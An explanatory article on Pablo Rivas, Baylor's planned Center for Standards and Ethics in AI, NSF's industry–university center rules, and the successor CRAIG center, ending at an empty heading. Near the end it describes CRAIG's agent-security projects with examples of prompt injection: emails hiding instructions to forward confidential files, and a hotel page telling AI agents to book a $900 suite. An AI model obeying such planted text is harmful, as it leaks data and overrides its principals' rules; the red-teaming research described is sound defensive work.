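# Pablo Rivas and the Center for Standards and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at Baylor University

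## Pablo Rivas and how NSF's industry–university centers work

The Center for Standards and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (CSEAI) was a proposed research center meant to help companies and government agencies apply ethical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Pablo Rivas, a computer scientist then at Baylor University in Waco, Texas, directed its planning in 2022 and 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, paid for the planning but never funded an operating center under the CSEAI name. In August 2025, NSF funded the Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG), which Ohio State University leads with Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers as partners.

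CSEAI's planning grant and CRAIG's award came from NSF's Industry–University Cooperative Research Centers (IUCRC) program. In an IUCRC, companies and government agencies pay membership fees and vote on research projects, university researchers carry out the projects, and NSF pays for administration. The program dates from 1973, according to NSF's *Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers Program (I/UCRC)*, and Ohio State University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG)* reports more than 80 active centers.

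### Rivas's career

Rivas worked in industry before entering academic research. Baylor University's *Dr. Pablo Rivas*, a faculty profile from his years there, lists him as a systems integrator engineer at the car-parts maker TRW Automotive from 2000 to 2008. During those years he earned two degrees in Mexico, in computer science and electrical engineering. He completed a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at El Paso in 2011 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Baylor from 2012 to 2015.

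He then taught at Marist College (now Marist University) in New York State until 2020. His course there, "Technology, Ethics, and Society", drew students from many majors. Rivas said the students from other fields got the computer scientists "to think about moral theory and applied ethics". His dean, Roger Norton, described him in Marist's *Do Ethics Apply to AI?* (2019) as an ordained minister as well as a computer scientist.

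Rivas returned to Baylor as an assistant professor in 2020 and took on the planning of CSEAI in 2022. He also led a $314,284 NSF project that was separate from both centers. In *Baylor Researchers Lead Interdisciplinary Team Identifying Illicit Activity Online in NSF-Funded Grant*, Smith (2022) described the project as a search for signs of human trafficking and stolen goods in online sales listings.

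He has since left Baylor. CRAIG (2025) still listed him as Baylor's site director, the person who leads a center's work at one of its universities, in November 2025. Marist University's *Pablo Rivas* now lists him as an associate professor, and Baylor University's *Center on Responsible AI and Governance* names Jean Gao as site director.

The Marist profile also calls Rivas the director of CRAIG, which appears to be an error. *CRAIG -- Moritz College of Law Center* (Smith and Barnett, 2026), an email exchange between two Ohio State administrators, names the law professor Dennis Hirsch as center director. The confusion may come from the grant paperwork, because Rivas's profile lists him as principal investigator, the researcher answerable to NSF for a grant, on a $510,814 CRAIG award that is presumably Baylor's share. Under NSF's rules, the principal investigator at the lead university directs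 the whole center, and those at partner universities are site directors.

### From planning grant to operating center

Those rules are in NSF's *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* (2020), a call for proposals that NSF has since archived. The call still matters to existing centers because NSF's *Membership Agreement*, the contract that every member signs, gives the call precedence over a center's bylaws. According to NSF's *IUCRC solicitation*, the program is active but is not accepting proposals, and NSF expects to release an updated call later in 2026 if it has the funds. The University of Alabama (2026), which held a planning meeting in March for a proposed center, reposted that notice on July 9.

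Under the 2020 call, universities that want to start a center first send NSF a short preliminary proposal. Program officers reply with "encourage" or "discourage", though a discouraged group may still apply. Each university then submits a full proposal for a planning grant of up to $20,000, which lasts up to 12 months. Rivas's grant for CSEAI was $19,996.

No company has to commit money at this point. But the lead university must supply letters of interest from at least nine possible members for each university in the group, so a group of three needs at least 27 letters. Each letter explains how and why an organization might support the center.

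The planning grant pays mainly for training and recruitment. The prospective directors attend an NSF "boot camp" on finding members and running a center. They also hold a two-day workshop where companies and agencies discuss what research they would want. By the end of the grant, the universities need letters of financial commitment, in which each organization promises a stated annual fee if NSF funds the center. These are much harder to get from companies than letters of interest. A planning grant does not guarantee that NSF will fund a center. Groups that have already done this work can ask NSF to waive the planning stage.

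A center's first multi-year grant, called a Phase I award, lasts five years, and the center can then apply for five more. The table lists the amounts NSF set for centers with more than one university.

| Stage | Length | NSF funding per university, per year | Minimum full memberships per university | Minimum membership fees per university, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | Up to 1 year | $20,000 in total | None | None |
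| Phase I | 5 years | $150,000 | 3 | $150,000 |
| Phase II | 5 years | $100,000 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Phase II+ | 5 years | $150,000 | 6 | $300,000 |

Phase II+ is an alternative to Phase II for centers that can recruit more members. Phase III is open only to centers that reached Phase II under earlier calls. The minimums apply to the center as a whole, so a four-university center such as CRAIG needs the equivalent of 12 full memberships and $600,000 in fees each year of Phase I. Two half-price associate memberships count as one full membership. Fees must be paid in cash, and donated equipment does not count. A single-university center needs more per university, with a minimum of eight memberships and $400,000 a year in Phase I.

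NSF checks these numbers every year. A center that falls short has another year to recover, after which NSF may withhold funds or end the awards early. To move on to Phase II, a center must also meet the requirement summed over all five years, so it has to make up a shortfall in one year by exceeding the minimum in another. NSF gives the example of a two-university center, which needs six memberships a year, or 30 in total. The center passes if it has 6, 5, 6, 6 and 7 memberships in successive years, but fails if it has only 6 in the last year, because its total is then 29. NSF expects centers to support themselves once its funding ends.

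### Who pays, and who chooses the research

NSF's money covers the center's operating costs, including faculty time, board meetings and travel to recruit members. A center needs advance approval to spend any of it on research. The universities contribute faculty, students and infrastructure, and the members' fees pay for the research.

NSF also lets a university use no more than 10 percent of those fees for overhead, the indirect costs of buildings and administration that universities normally charge to research grants. The rest, at least $45,000 of a $50,000 fee, must go to the direct costs of research. The limit does not apply to NSF's own contribution, on which universities charge the overhead rate they have negotiated with the federal government.

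Each member has one representative on the Industry Advisory Board (IAB), which decides how to use the members' pooled fees. IABs meet twice a year to discuss progress and select new projects, according to NSF's *Center Calendar*. Under the 2020 call, a full member has one vote and an associate member, which pays half the fee, has half a vote. An organization can buy several memberships but cannot have more than two votes. In one of NSF's examples, a company that pays $150,000 to a center where full membership costs $50,000 still gets only two votes.

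Two further rules guard against conflicts of interest. Startups founded by the center's researchers and foundations tied to its universities may contribute money but cannot vote. NSF forbids any voting method that would let one member fully fund a project of its own choice, because it regards that as contract work.

NSF's 2020 call describes the board as advisory, whereas its *Joining a Center* tells prospective members that the board "ranks and selects" projects. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the research depends on the members' money. In a center on AI ethics, that dependence gives companies that build or use AI a large say in which questions about AI receive funding. Pooled voting keeps any one company from controlling the agenda, but the members as a group could still pass over a question that none of them wanted to pay for.

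### Members' rights to the results

Members have less control over what happens to the finished research. IUCRC projects are supposed to be pre-competitive, meaning they address problems several companies share, before any of them turns the work into a product. NSF expects researchers to publish the results.

The NSF membership agreement sets the terms, and members cannot negotiate its text. Universities keep the right to publish. A member can read a paper before publication and request a delay, in writing and with reasons, up to the maximum set in the agreement. The agreement gives members no right to block a paper permanently.

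The universities own any inventions. Every member is entitled to a nonexclusive, royalty-free license to use them, and members that take the license agree to pay the costs of obtaining and maintaining the patent. Members can also use the center's software for free. They may sell it, with or without improvements, if they pay the center a negotiated royalty.

NSF also allows two versions of the agreement that are more open. In one, the center releases all its software as open source. In the other, work that membership fees helped pay for enters the public domain after members review it. Either seems to suit research on ethical standards, since a method for checking AI systems is more useful when many organizations use it.

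### What an AI ethics standard is

An AI ethics standard is a published document that turns an ethical aim, such as fairness or transparency, into requirements or procedures that an organization can follow. It is more specific than a list of principles and, unlike a law, is usually voluntary.

Rivas gave an example in 2019 that helps show the difference. He described software that predicted who was at high risk of committing a crime. In one study, it misidentified African Americans at twice the rate of white people. A list of principles would establish that such software should be fair. The 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from an EU-sponsored expert group are largely of this type. Fairness is one of their goals, but a developer still has to decide which errors to measure for which groups, and who in the company is responsible for the result.

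IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, gives developers a procedure for that work. Its publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is a professional association that also publishes the standards behind Wi-Fi. The standard is part of IEEE's 7000 series on ethical questions in technology. Developers who follow it identify the people a system may affect, examine whether the data represent them adequately, and assess the risk of unfair outcomes. They record these decisions in a "bias profile" and keep checking the system as data and conditions change. Developers of the crime-prediction software who followed the standard would have to consider how its errors fell on different groups and document what they did about those errors. The standard does not set one acceptable error rate for every system.

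ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, applies to an organization as a whole. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the organization's policies and procedures for overseeing the AI it develops or uses. The organization has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, conduct internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. Certification is evidence about how a company manages AI, but it does not show that any particular system is fair.

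A law applies to everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalize those who break it. Companies generally choose whether to adopt a standard, although a law or contract can make one compulsory. For instance, a customer might require its suppliers to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Following a standard may help a company meet its legal duties, but does not by itself prove that the company has met them.

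Rivas had some involvement in IEEE's work before he planned CSEAI. Marist University reported in 2019 that he had been invited to join two IEEE working groups, one on algorithmic bias and the other on empathic technology (systems that detect or respond to human emotion). A later speaker biography, Marist University's *Pablo Rivas*, lists him in the working groups for the 7000 series. Both accounts come from a university where he worked and later spoke, and it is unclear from them how much he contributed to any published standard. He has also studied the standards, and in April 2025 he and Warren Huang presented a conference paper on IEEE 7003.

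By the time of the CSEAI planning grant, the number of such documents had itself become a problem. In *Standards and Ethics in AI*, a call for papers for a journal issue that closed to submissions in August 2023, Rivas and Bejarano described a "swarm" of AI ethics standards and regulations under development around the world. The grant's abstract, which Rutgers University published, opens with the same observation and gives CSEAI the task of helping industry and government adopt these standards and regulations.

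## The plan for CSEAI, 2022–2023

Baylor planned CSEAI with Rutgers University and the University of Miami, and each university had its own NSF planning grant. According to Rivas's Marist University profile, he was the principal investigator on Baylor's $19,996 grant, award 2136961. Rutgers's $20,000 grant ran from March 1, 2022 to July 31, 2023. That is five months longer than the usual limit, so NSF presumably extended it.

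The University of Miami Institute for Bioethics and Health Policy lists Miami's grant, without an amount or dates, among the projects it received or contributed to. The list marks projects whose principal investigator came from the institute. Miami's CSEAI grant is unmarked, so its leader probably worked elsewhere in the university. If Miami also received about $20,000, NSF spent roughly $60,000 on planning the center. Under NSF's Phase I rules, a center with three universities would have needed nine full memberships and $450,000 in fees every year.

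Rivas's Baylor faculty profile lists him as director from 2022, with "Planning" in parentheses. Baylor later dropped that qualification. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Baylor magazine article, described CSEAI's work in the present tense 19 months after the Rutgers grant ended. *Responsible AI*, a Baylor web page, still presented CSEAI as the university's IUCRC in June 2026, ten months after NSF funded CRAIG. Readers of either could easily mistake CSEAI for an operating center.

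### What the center would have offered

The grant abstract that Rutgers University published treats the adoption of AI ethics standards mainly as a problem of know-how. It does not address companies that understand a standard but consider it too expensive to follow.

According to the abstract, the center's researchers would work on the "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable" development of AI. The US Department of Defense adopted these five ethical principles for AI, in the same order, in 2020. To the department, "traceable" means staff can understand and audit how a system works, and "governable" means people can detect unintended behavior and shut the system off. The abstract also mentions that the center might keep its files on a cloud service approved by the department. The planners may have hoped to recruit defense agencies or contractors, although the abstract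 names no prospective members.

The center planned to release "specific ethics assessment tools", which the abstract does not describe further. A tool for IEEE 7003, for instance, might calculate a system's error rates for different groups of people and record them in the bias profile that the standard requires.

The center would also produce best practices for AI. It would license some of these or share them through publications, conference talks and a CSEAI summer school. Licensing could have slowed adoption outside the center, since a company is less likely to use a procedure it has to pay for. This would have affected members less, because NSF's membership agreement gives them rights to a center's software and inventions.

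Baylor would run two online repositories for all three universities, one open to the public and one for members only. According to the abstract, their contents would include meeting materials, workshop information, details of research topics, and publications. After the center closed, an archiving service would take over the public site.

Finally, the center would recruit and train undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and encourage them to pursue careers in AI ethics. Companies that wanted to adopt a standard would then have more people to hire who knew how.

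A 2023 paper at IEEE's ETHICS conference, *Bridging Industry, Government, and Academia for Socially Responsible AI*, introduced the initiative to other researchers.

### The research Rutgers proposed

One of the three research topics the abstract lists for Rutgers is "intelligible model explanations for deeply sensed environments and cyber-physical systems". A deeply sensed environment is a place full of sensors, such as an office building with sensors for temperature, movement and electricity use in every room. In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment, such as a power grid or a factory robot.

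AI models in these settings may base a decision on readings from hundreds of sensors. Common explanation methods score how much each input contributed. Those scores work reasonably well for a loan application, where the inputs are facts such as income and debt, but they are much less helpful when the most important input is a vibration that one of 300 sensors recorded four seconds earlier. An intelligible explanation would describe events that people recognize. For example, a monitoring system in an elderly person's home might report that it called for help because someone fell in the kitchen and did not get up.

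Rutgers also proposed research on privacy-aware learning for sensors, which often reveal more than they were installed to measure. An electricity meter, for example, can show when a family is asleep or away. Privacy-aware learning trains a model to do its intended task while limiting what it exposes about people. One approach removes unnecessary detail on the device before the data leave it. Another adds random noise during training, which makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether it was trained on a particular person's records. More noise gives stronger privacy but usually a less accurate model.

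The last topic was federated learning for nonconvex problems. Federated learning allows several organizations, such as hospitals, to train one model without pooling their data:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records. It sends back only the model's updated parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior.
3. The server averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the new version.
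4. The hospitals and the server repeat these steps until the model stops improving.

The records never leave the hospitals, although the parameters can still leak some information about them.

Training a model means searching for the parameters that give the lowest error. In a convex problem the error is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the bottom. Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, where the error can have many separate valleys, and averaging good models can produce a bad one. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w*² − 1)². The error is zero when *w* is 1 or −1. If one hospital's training ends at 1 and another's at −1, both have a perfect model, but the average is 0, where the error is 1. In practice the server averages often, before the models drift so far apart, but differences between the hospitals' data still move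 the models toward different parameters.

The work on explanations and privacy could have helped companies meet requirements that are common in ethics standards. Federated learning is also useful for privacy, but the nonconvex case is a general machine learning problem only loosely related to standards. None of the three topics covered which standards a company should adopt or how to comply with them. Guidance on those questions, which is central to CSEAI's stated mission, would have had to come from the other universities or later projects.

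The abstract lists no topics for Baylor or Miami. Baylor University later described the center's work as detecting and reducing bias and making AI more transparent, which may reflect Baylor's own plans. Miami's bioethics institute had led a World Health Organization project on ethics, computing and resource allocation during the Covid-19 pandemic, and might have brought similar expertise to CSEAI.

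### Papers from the planning period and after

CSEAI funded no member-selected research projects because it had no advisory board to choose them and no membership fees to pay for them. Rutgers's topics were proposals that members could have voted down if the center had opened.

At least one research paper, Rashid and Rivas's *A Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Model Safety* (2025), credits Baylor's planning grant. It also credits two larger grants, one for Rivas's project on online sales listings and one for a $1.5 million cybersecurity program. The planning grant makes up about 1 percent of the three grants' combined value, and the paper appeared more than a year after the planning period, so the acknowledgment is weak evidence that planning money paid for much of the work.

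The paper proposes a way to measure how easily small changes to an image can cause errors in a vision-language model, an AI model that handles images and text together. Rashid and Rivas tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, on 300 photographs from the standard Caltech-256 collection. They added random noise to each photograph in small steps until CLIP first misidentified the object in it. CLIP misidentified an airplane as a hot dog at a noise level of 0.10, but did not misidentify a telephone as a soda can until the noise reached 0.75.

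They did this with three types of noise. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a random amount that is usually small, uniform noise makes every shift within a range equally likely, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. For each type, Rashid and Rivas averaged the noise at which CLIP first failed into a single pattern and then added it to new images.

Rashid and Rivas compared the results with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a well-known deliberate attack. FGSM uses the model's calculations to find which direction to shift each pixel to increase the error. The table gives the accuracy they report and the relative loss calculated from it.

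| Change to the images | CLIP's accuracy | Loss relative to unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 67.54% | 28.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 66.80% | 29.7% |
| Uniform noise | 66.56% | 29.9% |
| FGSM | 9.35% | 90.2% |

Rashid and Rivas combine the two kinds of loss into one "Vulnerability Score":

Vulnerability Score = *w*₁ × loss from noise + *w*₂ × loss from FGSM

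The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, and users choose them according to whether accidental noise or deliberate attacks worry them more. With the Gaussian result, CLIP scores about 35 if noise gets 90 percent of the weight and about 84 if FGSM does. Two companies could compare their scores only if they had agreed on the weights, which a published standard could set.

The experiment is also small. Its 300 photographs amount to little more than one for each of Caltech-256's 256 categories, and testing a single model cannot show whether the score ranks models sensibly. Rashid and Rivas do not state how strong they made the FGSM attack, so it is hard to know how much of the gap between noise and FGSM comes from the method itself. Still, the score is a simple example of what an assessment tool might look like, although it measures reliability and not fairness.

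Rivas's research group also worked on bias. In *Fairness issues, current approaches, and challenges in machine learning models*, Jui and Rivas (2024) reviewed 94 articles selected from four research databases. Earlier reviews mostly sorted methods for reducing bias by when a developer applies them. A developer can rebalance the data before training, add a fairness requirement during training, or adjust the model's decisions afterward. Jui and Rivas sorted the methods by the problem they address, such as biased data or predictions that nobody can explain, and listed the limitations of each method. Sorting by problem is probably more useful to a company that has found a problem and needs to fix it.

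One problem they cover is that definitions of fairness can conflict. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive decisions to the same proportion of each group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same true and false positive rates for each group. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay their loans at different rates. A lender that predicted correctly who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would approve a larger share of one group. A company therefore has to choose a definition itself before it can assess its system.

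### The journal issue and the promised outputs

Rivas and Bejarano, who both worked at Baylor, edited the *Standards and Ethics in AI* issue of the journal *AI*. Their call for papers does not mention CSEAI, but it has a similar practical aim. They asked for case studies, quantitative measures of fairness and reports on how standards develop, and warned that they might discourage philosophical papers.

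The issue that Rivas and Bejarano edited contains 15 papers. In one, *From Trustworthy Principles to a Trustworthy Development Process* (2023), Hohma and Lütge compared common documents on AI governance with European regulation. They found that existing measures covered many of the regulatory demands but were often too vague to apply. This supports CSEAI's premise that companies need practical help. Hohma and Lütge also found that many AI providers were waiting for final regulations before acting, and better guidance alone might not have changed that.

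In another paper, *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (2023), Rigley and colleagues reviewed how standards treat animals and the environment. Standards that described themselves as human-centered tended to give these concerns lower priority than others did. A center that helped companies adopt such a standard would also have spread a judgment about whose interests matter.

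The abstract describes a working center, so the planning grants did not oblige the universities to deliver what it promised. A few pieces do exist. Rivas's Marist University profile gives the address of the CSEAI website, and he gave a keynote talk on trustworthy AI in June 2023, during the planning period. The profile lists many of his publications, grants and talks, but it mentions no CSEAI assessment tool, licensed best practices or summer school. Baylor researchers published the two papers above on AI safety and fairness with Rivas, but they might well have done so without CSEAI.

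## The center that was funded, and its projects

CRAIG includes two of CSEAI's three universities, Baylor and Rutgers, but not the third, Miami. Ohio State and Northeastern are new, and Ohio State leads CRAIG, whereas Baylor led CSEAI. The universities' announcements of CRAIG do not mention CSEAI. The link between the two is an inference from Rivas's role in both and from their shared universities and research topics.

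Rutgers's topics are the clearest sign of continuity. For CSEAI, it had proposed research on explanations and privacy in places full of sensors. The NSF abstract for Rutgers's CRAIG award lists "privacy and transparency in smart, sensed environments" among the new center's core questions, according to *IUCRC Phase I*, a copy of the award record on the commercial website Bureauify.

The new group had formed by January 2025, about 17 months after Rutgers's planning grant ended. Baylor Magazine's *Equipping Ethical Leaders* (January 7, 2025) lists all four universities and calls Rivas CRAIG's site director at Baylor. It also calls CRAIG an NSF-funded research center, though any NSF funding at that point could only have been for planning. Later that month, Rivas said on Baylor University's podcast that the group was waiting for NSF's next funding cycle and that companies had committed to pay.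 He learned of the award at the end of July, according to Baylor Line's *How AI Has Influenced Higher Education*.

### Leadership and NSF funding

Dennis Hirsch, the center director, is a professor of law and computer science who began his teaching career in environmental law. In Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Guiding AI with values that protect us all*, he compares the privacy and fairness problems that AI causes to pollution from factories. He thinks the history of environmental law can help governments and companies prevent such harm "without crushing innovation". CRAIG belongs to Ohio State's law college, while the university's three other IUCRCs are all in engineering, as Smith and Barnett noted. Hirsch's co-investigators at Ohio State come from computer science, business and data science, according to the university's data analytics institute (TDAI, 2025).

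The table shows who led each site in 2026, what each university contributes to the research, and the NSF funding reported for it.

| University | Site director (field) | Contribution to research | Reported NSF award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Dennis Hirsch (law and computer science) | AI auditing, explanations and governance | No separate figure |
| Baylor | Jean Gao (computer science) | Preventing AI errors and making models easier to interpret | $209,000 or $510,814 |
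| Northeastern | John Basl (philosophy) | Ethics | $174,000 |
| Rutgers | Jorge Ortiz (electrical and computer engineering) | Privacy, auditing methods and a test site for transport technology | $510,816 |

FindGrants, another commercial website that copies NSF's records, lists up to $209,000 for Baylor, with an end date of September 30, 2030, but Rivas's Marist profile gives $510,814, which is $2 less than Rutgers's award. The close match suggests that NSF planned to give Baylor and Rutgers about $511,000 each over five years. NSF often pays multi-year grants in installments, so the $209,000 may be what it had committed when FindGrants copied the record. The same may be true of the $174,000 that FindGrants lists for Northeastern.

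Ohio State Alumni Magazine reports that NSF funded CRAIG with $1.47 million but doesn't make clear whether that is Ohio State's share or the total for all four universities. It is probably not Ohio State's share, because NSF's 2020 call limits each university to $150,000 a year, or $750,000 over the five years of Phase I. If it is the total, the lower figure for Baylor would leave about $576,000 for Ohio State, which is within the limit, but this calculation may mix installments with five-year totals.

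### The change of site director at Baylor

A leaflet that CRAIG produced in November 2025 still listed Rivas as Baylor's site director and principal investigator. CRAIG's *Request for Proposals*, released on April 1, 2026, lists Jean Gao as site director and co-principal investigator. The CRAIG and Baylor pages that list Gao give no reason for the change and don't indicate whether it came before or after Rivas moved to Marist.

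Gao joined Baylor in July 2025 as chair of the computer science department, according to Baylor University's *Dr. Jean Gao*. She had managed research grants in biology at NSF from 2019 to 2023 and then in genomics at the National Institutes of Health. Her own research is mainly on algorithms for large medical datasets, whereas Rivas had worked on AI ethics standards for years.

Four other Baylor researchers are co-investigators, according to CRAIG's *Leadership team*. Chen Zhao studies fairness in AI, which is close to the work on bias that Rivas's group did. Baylor University lists the others as Carlos Torres, who works on AI governance and security; Xiao Shou, who works on machine learning; and Liang Dong, who works on AI in communications and cyber-physical systems.

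### Members and their fees

CRAIG's membership grew during its first year. Northeastern Global News' *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center*, published in November 2025, named six companies. Baylor University listed nine in June 2026. By November 2026 Ohio State University listed eleven:

- the insurers American Family Insurance and Nationwide
- the drugmaker Merck and the drug distributor Cardinal Health
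- the carmakers Ford and Honda
- the technology companies Cisco and Meta
- the industrial companies Fortive and Worthington Steel
- the private jet company NetJets

Bread Financial, which was on both earlier lists, was no longer listed. Four of the eleven (Nationwide, Cardinal Health, Worthington Steel and NetJets) are headquartered in the Columbus area, near Ohio State. The list contains no government agencies. Most members are probably more concerned with using AI safely in their own businesses than with selling AI models.

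A full membership costs $50,000 a year and carries two votes on the Industry Advisory Board. An associate membership, meant for smaller companies, costs $25,000 and carries one vote. Both vote counts are double those in NSF's 2020 call, so the ratio is the same.

Eleven members would pay $275,000 a year in fees if all were associates and $550,000 if all were full members. Universities can take 10 percent for overhead, which would leave $247,500 to $495,000. A typical CRAIG research award is $50,000 to $75,000, so the fees could pay for three to nine projects a year. CRAIG is funding four in 2026–2027, which would cost $200,000 to $300,000 at typical amounts.

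This calculation is only an illustration. It leaves out how many members are associates, whether any company bought more than one membership, and when each member paid. A company that joined after the board's June vote might not have contributed to the first projects. The calculation also leaves out any fees that CRAIG saved for later years or spent on other research.

Based on the same numbers, CRAIG seems to need more members. Eleven companies with one membership each could not reach NSF's yearly minimum of 12 full memberships and $600,000, even if all paid the full fee. CRAIG may have met the requirement if some companies bought extra memberships or if it has unlisted members.

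Ohio State University tells prospective members that every dollar they contribute yields an estimated $17 in research value. The estimate seems to compare one company's $50,000 fee with everything the center has to spend. Seventeen times that fee is $850,000, a plausible annual budget once NSF's money and the universities' contributions are added to the fees. But much of that budget comes from other members, and NSF's part pays mainly for administration. The estimate cannot mean that the center turns each dollar of fees into $17 of research, since it would then be doing at least $4.7 million of research a year.

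### How CRAIG chose its first projects

The April 2026 request was CRAIG's first, according to Ohio State University's *Call for Proposals* (2026). CRAIG repeats the same four steps every year. CRAIG set these dates for 2026:

1. **Needs.** Before the call, researchers consulted the member companies about which problems most needed research.
2. **Proposals.** Faculty at the four universities had from April 1 to April 27 to submit a brief proposal. By May 11 the center's leaders and members would choose eight to ten finalists, comment on their plans and help them find a collaborator at another of the universities. Final proposals were due on May 20.
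3. **Vote.** The finalists each had 20 minutes to present their projects at a board meeting at Ohio State on June 4 and 5. The board's decision was due by June 15.
4. **Research.** CRAIG planned to release the money in July so that projects could start in August or September.

Companies take part in all four steps, since each project also has an industry adviser. The adviser gives feedback and can help researchers get data, which may be worth as much to them as the money because they rarely get to see how a large insurer or carmaker manages its AI systems.

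The selection criteria include practical value to members, feasibility, collaboration between fields and universities, and work for students. Exceptional projects can receive up to $100,000, but no award lasts more than 12 months, and researchers must deliver useful results at regular intervals. These terms suit software prototypes and short case studies, but they would make it hard to find out, for instance, whether companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification cause fewer harmful AI errors over several years.

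### The projects for 2026–2027

Three of the four projects concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent might search a company's files, send emails or place orders, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Ohio State University publishes only the projects' titles and leaders, so the examples below illustrate the kinds of problems the titles suggest.

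Rajiv Ramnath, a computer scientist and one of CRAIG's co-investigators, leads "Agent-Guard", a project on auditing which data agents use. The title refers to "natural language-enforced" auditing, which suggests that a company could write its rules in ordinary English, such as "only the payroll department's agent can read salary records". The system would check each agent's requests for data against these rules. Managers and lawyers could write them without a programmer, but ordinary language is often ambiguous. If an agent requested a department's total wage bill, the system would have to determine whether that counts as a salary record.

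"AgentFuzz", led by the computer scientist Zhiqiang Lin, is about automated red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The name probably comes from fuzzing, an established way to test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs, recording which ones cause a failure, and trying variations on those. A fuzzing program could test an agent that handles email by sending it messages with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, then trying variations on any message the agent obeyed. This is much faster than testing by hand, but finding no failures does not prove that an agent is secure, since the program may not have tried the right attack.

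Sachin Kumar, another computer scientist, leads a project on "runtime governance", meaning controls that operate while an agent is working. One part concerns the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among the instructions an agent receives. Suppose a company tells its AI travel agent to spend no more than $300 a night on hotels. An employee asks for a room in Chicago, and a hotel's website contains hidden text telling AI agents to book the $900 suite. The company's rule should come first and the employee's request second, and the agent should not treat the website's text as an instruction. The other part of the project is a record of the agent's decisions that an auditor could check to see, for example, which instruction led to a booking.

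Rakesh Mallipeddi of Ohio State's business faculty leads the fourth project, on whether "lean" methods can help companies extend responsible AI practices across their operations. Lean management grew out of Toyota's production system and aims to remove steps that add cost or delay without adding value. A company with hundreds of AI tools might have one committee review each of them for bias, privacy and security. Lean methods could show where reviews get stuck and which low-risk tools need only a short check. The danger is that a company may mistake a slow step that catches problems for waste.

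CRAIG's page lists no results from any of the projects, which is unsurprising because they were due to start only a few months ago. Their one-year awards should end in mid to late 2027.

All four leaders work at Ohio State. Researchers from Baylor or the other universities may be taking part, since CRAIG encouraged joint proposals, but its list does not include collaborators. Ohio State probably had more potential applicants, since it has nine of the 17 faculty affiliates on CRAIG's July 2026 list. The schedule may have made partnerships difficult, because finalists had only nine days after their selection to meet the final deadline. Without knowing how many proposals came from each university, it is hard to tell whether members preferred Ohio State's projects or had few others to choose from.

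### Where standards fit in

CSEAI's stated purpose was to help organizations adopt AI ethics standards. CRAIG's 2026 request for proposals lists putting standards into practice as one of 16 suggested topics. The topics fall into four groups of four: technology, management, law and ethics, and social science. They include the security of AI agents, legal liability, workers' health and AI's energy use.

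CRAIG's questions about standards are also more skeptical than CSEAI's plan, which focuses on know-how. One is whether the technical measures that laws require are feasible. For example, a law might require a company to explain every decision its AI makes, even if no reliable method exists for the type of model it uses. Another question is how governance practices affect society and business performance, and research on this could show whether a standard is worth adopting.

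Baylor's description of CRAIG is closer to the original plan. It lists five research areas, one of which includes developing standards and evaluating governance frameworks based on ISO standards. The list also includes federated learning, which Rutgers had proposed to study for CSEAI.

Judging by their titles, none of the first four projects is mainly about standards, although some could help companies follow them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, for instance, could use the decision records in Kumar's project as evidence of how a company controls its agents. Three projects fall under technology and one under management, so none is led from law, ethics or social science, even though a law professor directs the center.

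It also left out a problem that Basl, the Northeastern philosopher, had described to Northeastern Global News in 2025. If many employers use the same AI model to screen job applicants, someone the model unfairly rejects may be unable to find work anywhere, whereas someone a human manager dislikes can try another manager. Basl hoped to use CRAIG to measure and reduce this effect, particularly in finance and insurance. Two of CRAIG's members are insurers, but a company that checks only its own decisions would not see that its competitors are turning away the same people.

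## What Rivas says the center is for

Rivas gave his fullest public account of CRAIG's purpose on *Baylor Connections*, the university's podcast, on January 24, 2025. NSF had not yet funded the center, so he was describing a plan. He said the "ultimate goal" was for academics and people from industry to "work side by side" on real problems with AI.

Baylor's researchers would test a company's product for vulnerabilities and fix any they found. They and the partner universities would help the company follow new regulations and standards. The company could then "put a stamp on their products that say, this is made responsibly". Consumers would trust the stamp, and Rivas hoped their trust would help the products be adopted more widely.

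Rivas spoke of bringing in a "client" and helping it create a product, but a center in NSF's IUCRC program is supposed to work on problems that several members share. CRAIG could develop a test for all its members to use, but testing one company's product would probably require a separate contract with Baylor.

Rivas had made a similar case on the same program in March 2021, a year before the CSEAI planning grants. He said he wanted to start a center that would help industry with research and compliance, but he gave a different reason why standards would increase adoption. He cited a study that found companies were holding back from AI because there was too little regulation and they feared consumers would sue them.

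The two reasons call for different kinds of evidence. A company worried about lawsuits needs detailed test results and records it could show a court, while a stamp is much better suited to consumers, who need something simple enough to recognize on a product.

Rivas doesn't appear to have repeated the idea of a stamp in public. Baylor University's *Navigating the Ethical Dilemmas of AI* (2025), an article about the January interview, quotes his remark about working side by side but leaves out the stamp. After NSF funded CRAIG, he told Baylor Line that the grant would make Baylor "a top place in the nation" for responsible AI. In October 2025 he spoke on a panel about AI accountability at Belmont University in Nashville. Belmont's *Bridging the AI Accountability Gap* lists the panel's questions, including which AI risks people underestimate, but not his answers.

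### Fairness, accountability and transparency

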